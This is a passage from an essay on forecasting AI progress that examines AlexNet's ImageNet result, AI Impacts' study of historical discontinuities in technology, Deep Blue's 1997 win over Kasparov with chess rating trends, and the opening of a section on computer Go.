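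The yearly rate is just as fragile, because it comes from a single gain. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 1.2 points higher, at 27.0%, AlexNet's jump would have been 7.8, 10.5 or 14.2 years, depending on the scale, and AI Impacts would have counted it as a substantial discontinuity on two of the three scales. If the error rate had been 1.2 points lower, at 24.6%, the jump would have been between 1.3 and 2.9 years, again depending on the scale.

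AI Impacts measures a discontinuity only if there are at least two earlier results, and ImageNet had exactly two. It separately judges whether a jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend, because a forecaster with sparse data should be less surprised when a new result differs from the projected trend.

With 100,000 test photographs, an error rate of 16.4% has a standard error of only about 0.12 percentage points, so the choice of photographs adds little uncertainty. Forecasters need to know how much the gain from the best new idea varies from year to year, and they can't estimate that from one earlier gain.

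### What a forecaster could have known in October 2012

Someone who had read widely had several reasons to expect a neural network to win, but little in the ImageNet results themselves suggested it.

A convolutional network running on graphics processing units (GPUs) had won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), its error rate was 0.56%, about half that of human test subjects and a sixth that of the best method without neural networks. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, February 2012) reported near-human accuracy on handwritten digits and new records on several other image benchmarks. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) also lists a 2012 contest win at tracing the structure of neurons in images. The AlexNet team described its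 own design as somewhat similar to Cireşan's.

These tasks were narrow, however. Traffic signs come in a few standard designs, and many vision researchers regarded the small-image benchmarks as toy problems. It was reasonable to doubt that the method would work on ordinary photographs in a thousand categories.

A paper from July 2012 should have weakened that doubt. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) described dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the other parts cannot rely on them. With dropout, a convolutional network reached a top-1 error rate (counting only the first guess) of 42.4% on the 2010 ImageNet photographs. The previous record was 45.7%. The AlexNet paper later reported 37.5%, so the group had published 3.3 points of its eventual 8.2-point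 improvement three months before the contest.

In the July paper, Hinton and colleagues also reported a record on a standard speech-recognition test, and noted that deep networks had already overtaken the older statistical models on that test and on more realistic speech tasks. Success with both images and speech made it less likely that the method suited only one kind of picture.

PASCAL VOC, an older image contest, offered a longer record. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues date it from 2006 in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. Competing programs had to recognise 20 kinds of object, such as cars, cats and sofas, and in one event had to draw a box around each. From 2009 the organisers kept the old photographs when they added new ones, which let them compare methods from different years on the same pictures.

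*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes the gains in locating objects between 2010 and 2012 as small, and says they came from combining existing systems and making minor changes to successful methods. This record cannot simply extend the ImageNet trend backwards, since the tasks and scoring differ, but it does suggest that ImageNet's modest gain in 2011 was normal for hand-designed features and that a cut in error of more than a third in one year was unusual. The other teams' 2012 results support this, since the second, third and fourth teams were within one point of each other and none beat the 2011 winner.

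This evidence suggests that AlexNet was partly the continuation of a trend that ImageNet's followers had not tracked. Convolutional networks on GPUs had been improving for at least two years on other benchmarks, and the 2012 contest was their first test on a large set of ordinary photographs.

### The next three contests

The old rate of progress did not return. The table gives the winning error rates, using the 16.4% entry for 2012.

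| Contest | Winning error rate | Cut in percentage points | Cut as a share of the previous error | Photographs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 28.0 |

As a share of the remaining error, the yearly cut was 9% before AlexNet and between 29% and 47% afterwards. That is a change of slope. In percentage points, the same results look more like a level jump in 2012, followed by progress at somewhat under twice the old rate. The points scale is misleading here, because a program with an error rate of 6.7% cannot gain another 9.4 points, however fast the field is moving. The choice of scale therefore affects the diagnosis of a jump as well as its size. (Formal tests for a changed rate need more results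 than this contest had by 2013.)

The programs also surpassed two human scores. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task without training, and their median error rate was 19%. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that rate, though nobody had yet measured how untrained people performed. An annotator who had studied the categories got 5.1% wrong on a sample of 1,500 photographs, and the 2015 winner had a lower error rate.

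Rival teams changed methods quickly. In 2012, one of the six classification teams used a neural network. In 2013 most entries did, and in 2014 almost all did. In a 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the vision community had switched within a year or two.

Before the switch, researchers at the workshop where the team presented its result argued about how much it meant. Girshick and colleagues reduced the argument to whether success at labelling whole photographs would carry over to locating objects in PASCAL VOC. They tested this by training a network on ImageNet's labels, adjusting it on the much smaller PASCAL set, and running it on about 2,000 candidate regions of each picture.

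Their system scored 53.7% on the 2010 PASCAL photographs. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. An earlier system that used the same candidate regions with hand-designed features had scored 35.1%, so most of the gain probably came from the network. The answer came in November 2013, about a year after the workshop.

But using a convolutional network did not guarantee a good result. Most entries in ImageNet's 2013 object-detection contest used one, and their scores varied widely. Girshick's system scored 31.4% on that test, against 24.3% for the best earlier system, which also used one.

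### The update that the evidence supported

In October 2012, a forecaster could be nearly certain that the 2013 winner would have an error rate of 16.4% or less, because the Toronto team could enter again and others could copy its method. Her forecast of how far the error rate would fall below 16.4% depended on whether she expected the 2012 result to be a one-time jump or the start of a change in the rate of progress.

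| Assumption for 2013 | Straight line | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump: the 2011 gain repeats | 14.0% | 15.0% | 15.6% |
| Change of slope: the 2012 gain repeats | 7.0% | 10.4% | 12.0% |

AI Impacts' rule of not assuming a faster pace after a single jump gives the forecasts in the top row, which were too pessimistic on every scale compared with the actual figure of 11.7%. A forecaster who used the logarithmic scale and weighted the two assumptions equally would have predicted about 12.7%, only one percentage point too high.

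She had reason to give the faster pace that much weight. The network had trained on only two GPUs for about a week, and faster ones were sure to come. The team's own entries showed that more data and more networks still reduced the error. The full paper, published in December, said that results should improve simply with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. These reasons to expect further large gains came from knowing how the program worked, which the trend line could not show. The case for a level jump was that ImageNet had supplied far more labelled photographs than earlier collections, and the first network to make good use of them might get a gain that nobody could repeat.

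The evidence justified high confidence that convolutional networks would lead image classification for the next few years. Together with the earlier contest wins, it also made success at locating objects more likely than not. The doubters at the workshop were still reasonable. Neural networks had caused great excitement in the 1980s and then disappointed, so a forecaster had a fair reason to wait for a second group to repeat the success on a different task.

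A forecaster in 2012 could not have justified a confident prediction that the winning error rate would fall below 4% by 2015. Even if the 36% cut had repeated every year, the rate would have been about 4.2% in 2015. The forecaster would have had to expect progress to average faster than in the record year, and nothing published by October 2012 showed that it would.

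## How often technological trends jump

AlexNet was roughly three to six years ahead of a trend that had only two earlier points. To judge whether such a lead is unusual, a forecaster needs to know how often and how far other trends have jumped. AI Impacts searched the history of technology to find out, hoping the answer would give a starting point for expectations about AI.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

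AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped, through questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on its website, and searches of Google Images for abrupt graphs. Its researchers then looked for historical data on a natural measure of each technology, and set aside the many suggestions for which they found none. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

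For each data point, a researcher chose which stretch of earlier data counted as the current trend. If a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, for example, the researcher might compare a 1992 result only with progress since 1967. The past rate was the average rate of change between the first and last points of the chosen stretch.

AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 100 years "large", but a large jump is not necessarily "robust", meaning clearly outside an established trend. For example, the data on European book production are fairly noisy and have only one point every fifty or hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the trend isn't surprising.

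Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of 100 years or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 1.4% of a trend's new data points and 14% of its total progress.

Ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, caused jumps in three trends for the height of structures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes all ten events.

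| Event | Measure | Approximate jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
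| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives per unit of weight from roughly half that of TNT to nearly twice. The early atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress if the earlier trend was exponential, and more than 3,000 if it was linear. The jump is there under any reasonable choice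 of trend, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than the chemical reactions in every earlier explosive.

The superconductor also came from unexpected physics. Until 1986, theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. That year researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, and a year later a related ceramic did so at 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* also measures the 1986 discovery as a jump of 26 years, but Grace did not count it as robust because the earlier records had been uneven.

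### Which measures jumped most

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they matched the purpose of the activity. A feature is something good that is not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure is close to the main purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day. AI Impacts also separated measures of usable products from technical measures, such as the energy of a particle accelerator.

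| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | Jumps per trend | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Product features account for 73 of the 88 jumps. One possible reason is that people search hard for improvements on the measures they care about most and usually find many small ones, as AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests. A designer can also produce a jump in one feature by accepting worse performance on others. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its payload was small, its barrel wore out quickly and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

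Even the atomic bomb does not appear to have brought a sudden gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. AI Impacts warns that these figures are rough, and the price for TNT covers only the explosive material. The first transatlantic telegraph, which took 16 hours to send 98 words, was an enormous improvement for short messages, but Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

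A headline about a jump in a single feature is therefore weaker evidence of a general advance than the size of the jump suggests, because features jump fairly often when broader measures do not. In AI, a record on one exam is closer to a feature, and the cost of getting a whole job done reliably is closer to performance. A forecaster who reads about the exam should look for the cost figure before revising her forecast much. She shouldn't put great weight on the exact difference in how often the two types jump, because AI Impacts had only six trends for product performance, and Grace notes that features may be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find.

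### What tends to follow a jump

When a forecaster sees a clear jump, she has to decide whether the faster pace will last. Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed fairly sharply in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. If the relationship is real, a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. Grace warned that this was a quick observation and that anyone relying on it should check it first.

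Grace found that 14 of 15 changes of slope came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how many jumps come with a change of slope. The published totals answer that only partly. Of the 20 trends that had any jump, 14 had at least one that coincided with a change of slope. Of the other 18 trends, at most one changed slope sharply. Across trends, then, jumps and changes of slope are strongly associated. But the 20 trends had 88 jumps between them, and Grace's count guarantees only that 14 of these, or 16%, came with a change of slope. The true share could be much higher, since several jumps in the same trend may have coincided with changes of slope.

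Part of the association also comes from how AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year, the rate increases to 20, and the next record comes two years later. The record will be 40 units higher, which is 20 years of progress at the old rate. After subtracting the two years that passed, AI Impacts would report a jump of 18 years, although there was no one-off gain. A faster rate can therefore produce a jump by itself if records are far enough apart. Such a jump still gives forecasters an early sign of the new rate, but it doesn't show that one-off gains lead to faster progress.

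The new rate may not last long either. After the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, Egyptian builders broke the height record four more times within about a century and reached 146.5 metres. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The superconductor record rose by an average of 5.7 degrees a year after 1986 and passed 130 kelvin within seven years. But Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the record for materials that need no extreme pressure then stood at about 133 kelvin for more than 30 years, before researchers raised it to about 150. At 5.7 degrees a year, it would have passed room temperature in that time. The faster pace did last for artificial light, whose maximum intensity grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years.

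In the worked example with Bayes' rule, the forecaster began with a 15% probability of a level jump and a 10% probability of a change of slope. Grace's observation is a reason to bring these numbers closer together, and perhaps to reverse them if the jump clearly departs from a long, smooth trend. It doesn't justify near-certainty that the new pace will continue, and it is only weak evidence about progress ten years later.

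### How far to trust the base rate

AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers studied many trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten events come from three measures of how fast people, messages and weapons could cross the Atlantic, so the list would have been shorter without those measures. Grace expected many small errors in the data but said she would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

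The choice of curve probably matters more than errors in the data. About a fifth of the 88 jumps are in the Royal Navy's ship sizes, and these disappear if the trend is fitted with a hyperbola. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) explains that one divided by the cube of a record ship's tonnage fell in nearly a straight line. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula implies infinitely large ships. Shortly before then, the curve predicted giant ships within a few years, so no ship could have been many years ahead of it.

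The Great Eastern, a civilian passenger ship, shows how much the size of a jump depends on the trend used for comparison. The ship was about six times larger by volume than any other afloat. It was 416 years early compared with an exponential trend in the navy's tonnage, but 11 years early on the hyperbola, the most that was possible in 1858. Nuño Sempere studied the ship separately in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, using the lengths of passenger ships. He put the jump at about 40 years, since a longer ship did not appear until 1899. Of the three estimates, only the 416-year one makes the ship a large discontinuity.

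Sempere ran into the same problem with the record for travelling around the world. The first aeroplane to beat the record of ships and trains, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the trend if he counted days saved, and 40.5 years ahead if he counted each halving of the time as equal progress. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 the figures were 1 year and 27.5 years. (The trend in days was a poor guide by then, because it would soon have predicted negative travel times.)

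To get a less selective sample, Sempere later took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he judged after brief reading that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called the discontinuities in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) "big". He guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' tests for large and robust jumps, which would be about 8% of the sample. AI Impacts had found at least one such jump in 32% of its trends.

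Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation replied that it had already covered seven of the 12 technologies Sempere listed as plausibly big jumps, and had confirmed three. If the same share of all 12 held up, about five of the 50 technologies would qualify, which is close to Sempere's own estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but seven cases are very few, and Sempere admitted that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. His sample still suggests that AI Impacts' selection of trends raised its figure considerably.

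### Which past cases resemble AI

A forecaster who accepts these figures still has to decide whether they apply to AI. AI Impacts would start from the rate for all technologies, and has not found a convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI. It considers the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree.

One argument for expecting a jump in AI comes from human evolution. People achieve vastly more than other apes, although little evolutionary time separates them, so a small improvement in AI might bring an equally sudden gain. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for skill at physics or engineering. If it had been, it might have produced animals somewhat worse than humans at these subjects long before it produced humans. People may also owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

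Another argument for expecting a jump in AI is that intelligence may depend on one fairly simple idea, which researchers could find in a single step. AI Impacts answers that society has discovered many simple things and jumps have still been rare. This answer is weaker than it seems, because nobody has counted how often simple and valuable discoveries cause jumps. The history of bridges and ships also provides very little evidence about whether a simple algorithm for intelligence exists, which is a question of computer science.

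People also disagree about feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. AI Impacts points out that feedback loops are common and seldom become fast enough to dominate, but it would take the argument seriously if quantitative models of the loop predicted very fast growth. People often compare this feedback to nuclear weapons. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the comparison is with a pile of nuclear fuel, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as more is added. The 7,000-year jump in explosive power is separate from that change in reactivity, so it can't support the analogy.

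In a 2008 debate described in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many inventions built on one another over decades or centuries. Sempere raised his one-in-ten estimate to about 30% for AI, and put the chance of a jump at perhaps 2% a year if AI is a technology that jumps. He said he had not done this in a principled way.

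These disagreements matter a great deal for forecasts of AGI, but much less for a new benchmark score, for which the most relevant cases are earlier AI results on similar measures. AI Impacts had only two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years. This is weak evidence that such jumps are rare, because even if half of all AI trends contained one, there would be a 25% chance of picking two that didn't.

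### Judging a model that is seven months ahead

The AI Impacts figures can't show whether it is unusual for a new model to be seven months ahead of the trend, because the investigation only recorded jumps of at least ten years. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have been rising by 14 points a year, so a seven-month lead is about 8 points, while a ten-year jump would be 140 points.

AI moves so fast that even an extraordinary event may amount to less than ten years of progress. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, a commenter considered the case of a secret American project that had spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. This ten-thousandfold difference amounted to slightly less than four years of progress, because the computation used in AI was growing so quickly.

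A result that is years ahead of the trend is more surprising when earlier results followed the trend closely. Grace found progress in computer chess so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out to her. The record for bridge spans is so uneven that only one of its eight jumps of more than ten years, the George Washington Bridge, seemed to her clearly outside the usual pattern.

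To judge the seven-month claim, a forecaster should therefore measure the spread of past frontier models (the most capable of their time) around their trend line. For each model, she fits the line to the models released before it, extends the line to the release date and records how many points the new model scored above or below it. She converts this gap to months by dividing it by the line's yearly rate and multiplying by twelve, then calculates the standard deviation of the gaps. Short extrapolations like this are fairly safe. Even *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, which is sceptical about predicting such AI from a trend, grants that a straight line that has held for a long time often continues for another year or two.

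The results in the table depend heavily on the spread of the gaps. The standard deviations are invented, and the chances assume that the gaps follow a normal distribution. The last column also assumes that, if progress had really changed, there would be a 40% chance of a lead of at least seven months.

| Standard deviation of past models | Chance that an on-trend model is at least 7 months ahead | Chance that at least one of 12 such models is | Likelihood ratio for a real change |
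|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1% | 11% | 41 |
| 5 months | 8% | 64% | 5 |
| 7 months | 16% | 87% | 2.5 |

The lead is strong evidence that something has changed if the spread is three months, but with a spread of seven months, an unchanged trend produces such a lead about once in six models. The third column matters if the forecaster heard about the model only because it was the most impressive of a dozen releases.

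She should fit each line only to earlier models, because including the new one would pull the line towards it and make its lead look smaller. She should also be careful with the normal distribution, which may understate how often very large gaps occur. She can check her estimate with a simple count. If none of 30 past models was seven months ahead, the true rate could still be almost 10%, since at that rate she would see none in 30 about 5% of the time. The uncertainty is larger if many of the 30 came from the same few companies and shared the same methods, because their gaps would tend to rise and fall together.

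## Deep Blue and the steady trend in computer chess

Computer chess improved steadily, and Deep Blue's victory was one of the most famous demonstrations in AI, so a forecaster can compare that event with decades of ratings.

IBM built Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In their first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game and the score was level after four, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe in *Deep Blue* how they then more than doubled the number of chess chips, to 480. They spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which scores positions.

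The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Kasparov's rating had reached a record 2,820 and that most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six. He won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. In the sixth he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½ to 2½. Newsweek's cover story called the match "The Brain's Last Stand", and IBM estimated that it had received $500 million of free publicity.

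### How little the score proves

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether Deep Blue was 50 Elo points stronger than Kasparov or 50 points weaker. The Elo formula gives it an expected score of 0.571 per game if it was stronger and 0.429 if it was weaker. If she counts each draw as half a win and half a loss, the likelihood ratio is

(0.571^3.5 × 0.429^2.5) / (0.429^3.5 × 0.571^2.5) = 0.571 / 0.429 ≈ 1.33

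If she had thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now give the stronger machine a probability of 57%. The two sides' points cancel except for the winning margin of one, so a score of 50½ to 49½ would have favoured the stronger machine by the same 1.33 to 1.

Counting draws as half-wins is a shortcut. She could instead treat a draw as a separate outcome, equally probable under both hypotheses. The three draws then cancel out, leaving Deep Blue's one extra win. Berg found draw rates between 35% and 55% for strong players with equal ratings. Rates in that range give a likelihood ratio between 1.6 and 1.9, which is still weak evidence.

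The result also depended on two mistakes by Kasparov. He resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed to be a draw, and he blundered in the sixth. If he had drawn both games, he would have won the match 3½ to 2½ against the same machine.

The forecaster would need a margin of about ten and a half match points to favour the stronger machine by 20 to 1. A machine rated 50 Elo points above Kasparov would take about 73 games, on average, to build that lead. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and did not accept that the match showed Deep Blue to be better than the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also warns that the win does not imply that Deep Blue had a higher Elo rating than Kasparov.

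### What the ratings had already shown

The Swedish Chess Computer Association had a much larger sample. It published ratings for chess programs based on thousands of games they played against one another on standard hardware. The top rating on its list rose from 1,631 at the end of 1984 to 2,337 at the end of 1996, or about 59 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the list from 1984 to 2018 and reports no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

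The most notable departure from the trend came in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points, equal to about four years of progress at the usual rate. The testers had just moved some programs to a much faster computer, and the average program gained about 120 points then. Without those 120 points, the jump would have equaled about two years of progress. Much of the remainder probably came from a new program, Deep Rybka 3, since other rating lists also jumped around then without a change of hardware.

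The top rating then hardly moved for four years, and by the end of 2012 it was back on the pre-2008 trend line. Even a forecaster who had treated the 2008 rise as a one-time jump would by then have overestimated the rating by more than 240 points.

The Swedish list has no rating for Deep Blue, because the association tested programs on standard computers and Deep Blue ran on custom chips. But Deep Blue's designers had built earlier special machines that played against people. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) puts Deep Thought about 350 points below Kasparov when he beat it in 1989, and Deep Thought 2 about 200 points below him by 1995. The table gives Deep Blue the rating implied by its 1997 score against Kasparov.

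| Year | Special machine | Approximate rating | Top of the Swedish list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Deep Thought | 2,425 | 2,027 | 400 |
| 1995 | Deep Thought 2 | 2,600 | 2,306 | 290 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2,880 | 2,418 | 460 |

Special-purpose chess machines were already hundreds of points ahead of ordinary programs in 1989, so Deep Blue's lead over them was not new. From 1989 to 1996, the top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 44 points a year. If Deep Thought's successors had improved at the same pace, the 1997 machine would have been rated about 2,780, with an expected score of about 2.6 points against Kasparov, compared with the 3.5 points Deep Blue actually scored.

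A forecaster who started from Deep Thought 2 would have expected a weaker machine, rated about 2,690. If Deep Blue was Kasparov's equal, it arrived about three years earlier than that forecast implied. Either way, the win was far short of a ten-year jump.

These comparisons are rough because six games leave a standard error of about 100 points on Deep Blue's rating, and the ratings come from different pools of players. Deep Thought's American rating was 2,552 in 1990, and *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports a figure above 2,650 for 25 games in 1988. Moravec's *Robot* (1998) plots a longer record, including special-purpose machines, that climbs steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. However, AI Impacts could not find the sources for his numbers.

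### Predictions made before 1997

The earliest forecasters had almost no trend to extend. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. In 1968 fellow AI pioneer John McCarthy told the Scottish champion, David Levy, that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy bet £500 that it would not. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to the program Deep Thought.

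By 1986 Levy had better data. He extrapolated from the ratings of chess programs between 1967 and 1985, and his trend line reached world-champion level in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's win. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated from past progress and expected computers to beat the best players by about 2000.

Levy seems not to have trusted his own line. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program could beat the world champion, and Levy answered 2014. The average, excluding anyone who said never, was 2005, and the median was about 2000. These figures come from an online discussion titled *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley 1993).

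Robert Hyatt, who worked on the program Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in the survey. In the 1993 discussion he changed his forecast to 2010–2020, because he had spent a couple of years trying and failing to get programs to tell when an isolated passed pawn was a strength and when it was a liability. Such a pawn has a clear path to promotion but no neighbouring pawns to protect it. His close knowledge of this one obstacle seems to have made his forecast worse. He was right about the weakness, but ratings had been rising for decades even though programs had many such weaknesses.

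The experts' accuracy depends on what counts as defeating the champion. Hyatt took the question to mean a match long enough to decide the title. Another test is whether a program has a higher rating than any human. AI Impacts dates that to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish list and Kasparov's rating was 2,851. By that test, the survey's average answer was one year early and Levy's line twelve years early.

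Deep Thought's designers based their forecast on search speed. Each extra ply (one move by one side) that the program looked ahead had added about 200 rating points and required about six times the speed. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes plans for a successor a thousand times faster than Deep Thought, which would let it search almost four plies deeper. The designers expected this to add about 800 points, for a rating of 3,400, and thought that with other improvements the machine might beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov conceded that it might defeat most grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself.

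The prediction was five years too early, largely because the hardware was late. The first chips for Deep Blue arrived in September 1995, and in the 1997 match the machine searched an average of 126 million positions a second, about an eighth of the planned speed.

Their rule connecting speed to strength did much better. In 1995 the team estimated that Deep Thought had needed another 550 points to equal Kasparov, which was the 350-point gap plus 200 points for the advantage he had gained by studying its games. They rounded this up to three plies, which required about 150 million positions a second, or 216 times Deep Thought's 700,000. Deep Blue searched 126 million, 180 times Deep Thought's speed, which was worth about 580 points under the rule. Kasparov had gained about 45 points since 1989, so the rule implied a nearly even match. The close agreement is partly luck, because the 200 points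 were a guess and the calculation ignores Deep Blue's better evaluation function. Still, anyone who knew the machine's speed had good reason to doubt that Kasparov would win easily.

### Why the win mattered more to the public than to forecasters

Deep Blue's win crossed a threshold, because a reigning world champion had never before lost a match to a machine under tournament conditions. It was news everywhere because people cared who was the best player in the world. Some journalists compared the likely damage to humanity's self-image with the impact of Galileo and Darwin. The public was right that something had changed, though whether chess reveals anything about intelligence in general is a separate question.

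A forecaster who had followed the ratings would have expected almost the same progress in computer chess over the next few years after the match as before it. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 59 points a year from 1984 to 1996 and by about 52 points a year from 1997 to 2007. Anyone who took Deep Blue's win as a sign of faster progress was wrong.

### The possibility of a stall

The trend could have stalled just short of the best humans, and a forecaster could not have ruled this out from the trend line, which would have been just as smooth until the stall. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other at different search depths and found that the gain from each extra ply fell considerably beyond eight plies. Later machines did not have this problem, but nobody could be sure of that in advance. According to the Computer History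 Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top human.

Deep Blue's 1997 win was fairly good evidence that special-purpose machines had not stalled far below Kasparov, although six games barely showed which player was stronger. If the machines had stalled at the level of Deep Thought 2, Deep Blue would have been 200 points weaker than Kasparov. The match score is about 4.6 times more probable if the two were equal than if Deep Blue was that much weaker. A forecaster who had given such a stall a 20% chance should therefore have cut this to about 5%.

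Deep Blue's win in 1997 could not show that machines would pull ahead of humans. Six years later the statistician Jeff Sonas still thought a lasting deadlock was possible. *Are chess computers improving faster than grandmasters?* (Sonas, 2003) analysed 742 games between leading programs and human players over fifteen years. The programs' results had improved by about 30 points a year overall, but recently they had made no progress against players rated above 2,550. Neither the top grandmasters nor the top computers had won a match against the other side in five years. Sonas argued that the best humans were improving too, and that it was "NOT inevitable" that computers would surpass them.

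The top rating on the Swedish list had meanwhile risen by 331 points between the end of 1998 and the end of 2003. Programs were improving quickly against one another but not visibly against the best humans, so a forecaster had reason to wonder whether the list still measured strength against top humans. Programs on ordinary desktop computers then won decisive matches against human players in 2005 and 2006, the second against the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. The earlier drawn matches were good evidence that the full 331 points did not carry over to play against top humans, but there were too few of them to show that computers had stopped improving.

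## Go before 2016 and adjusting a trend for hardware, money and effort

For most of its history, computer Go improved about as steadily as computer chess, but hobbyists and academics did nearly all of the work. By 2015 Google and Facebook had joined them. To judge how early AlphaGo was, a forecaster has to compare it with the old trend and then estimate how much of the difference came from the new money and hardware.

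### Handicap stones and the long trend

Beginners at Go start at about 30 kyu and work up to 1 kyu. Strong amateurs then rise from 1 dan to 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. A weaker player can take a handicap by placing several stones on the board before the opponent's first move, and each amateur grade is worth about one stone. The handicap that the best program needs against a top professional therefore roughly measures the gap in strength between them.

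*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that faster hardware contributed about half of the gain. Progress was less steady from year to year. In a series of prize matches against young trainee professionals, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not fall over another three-year period.

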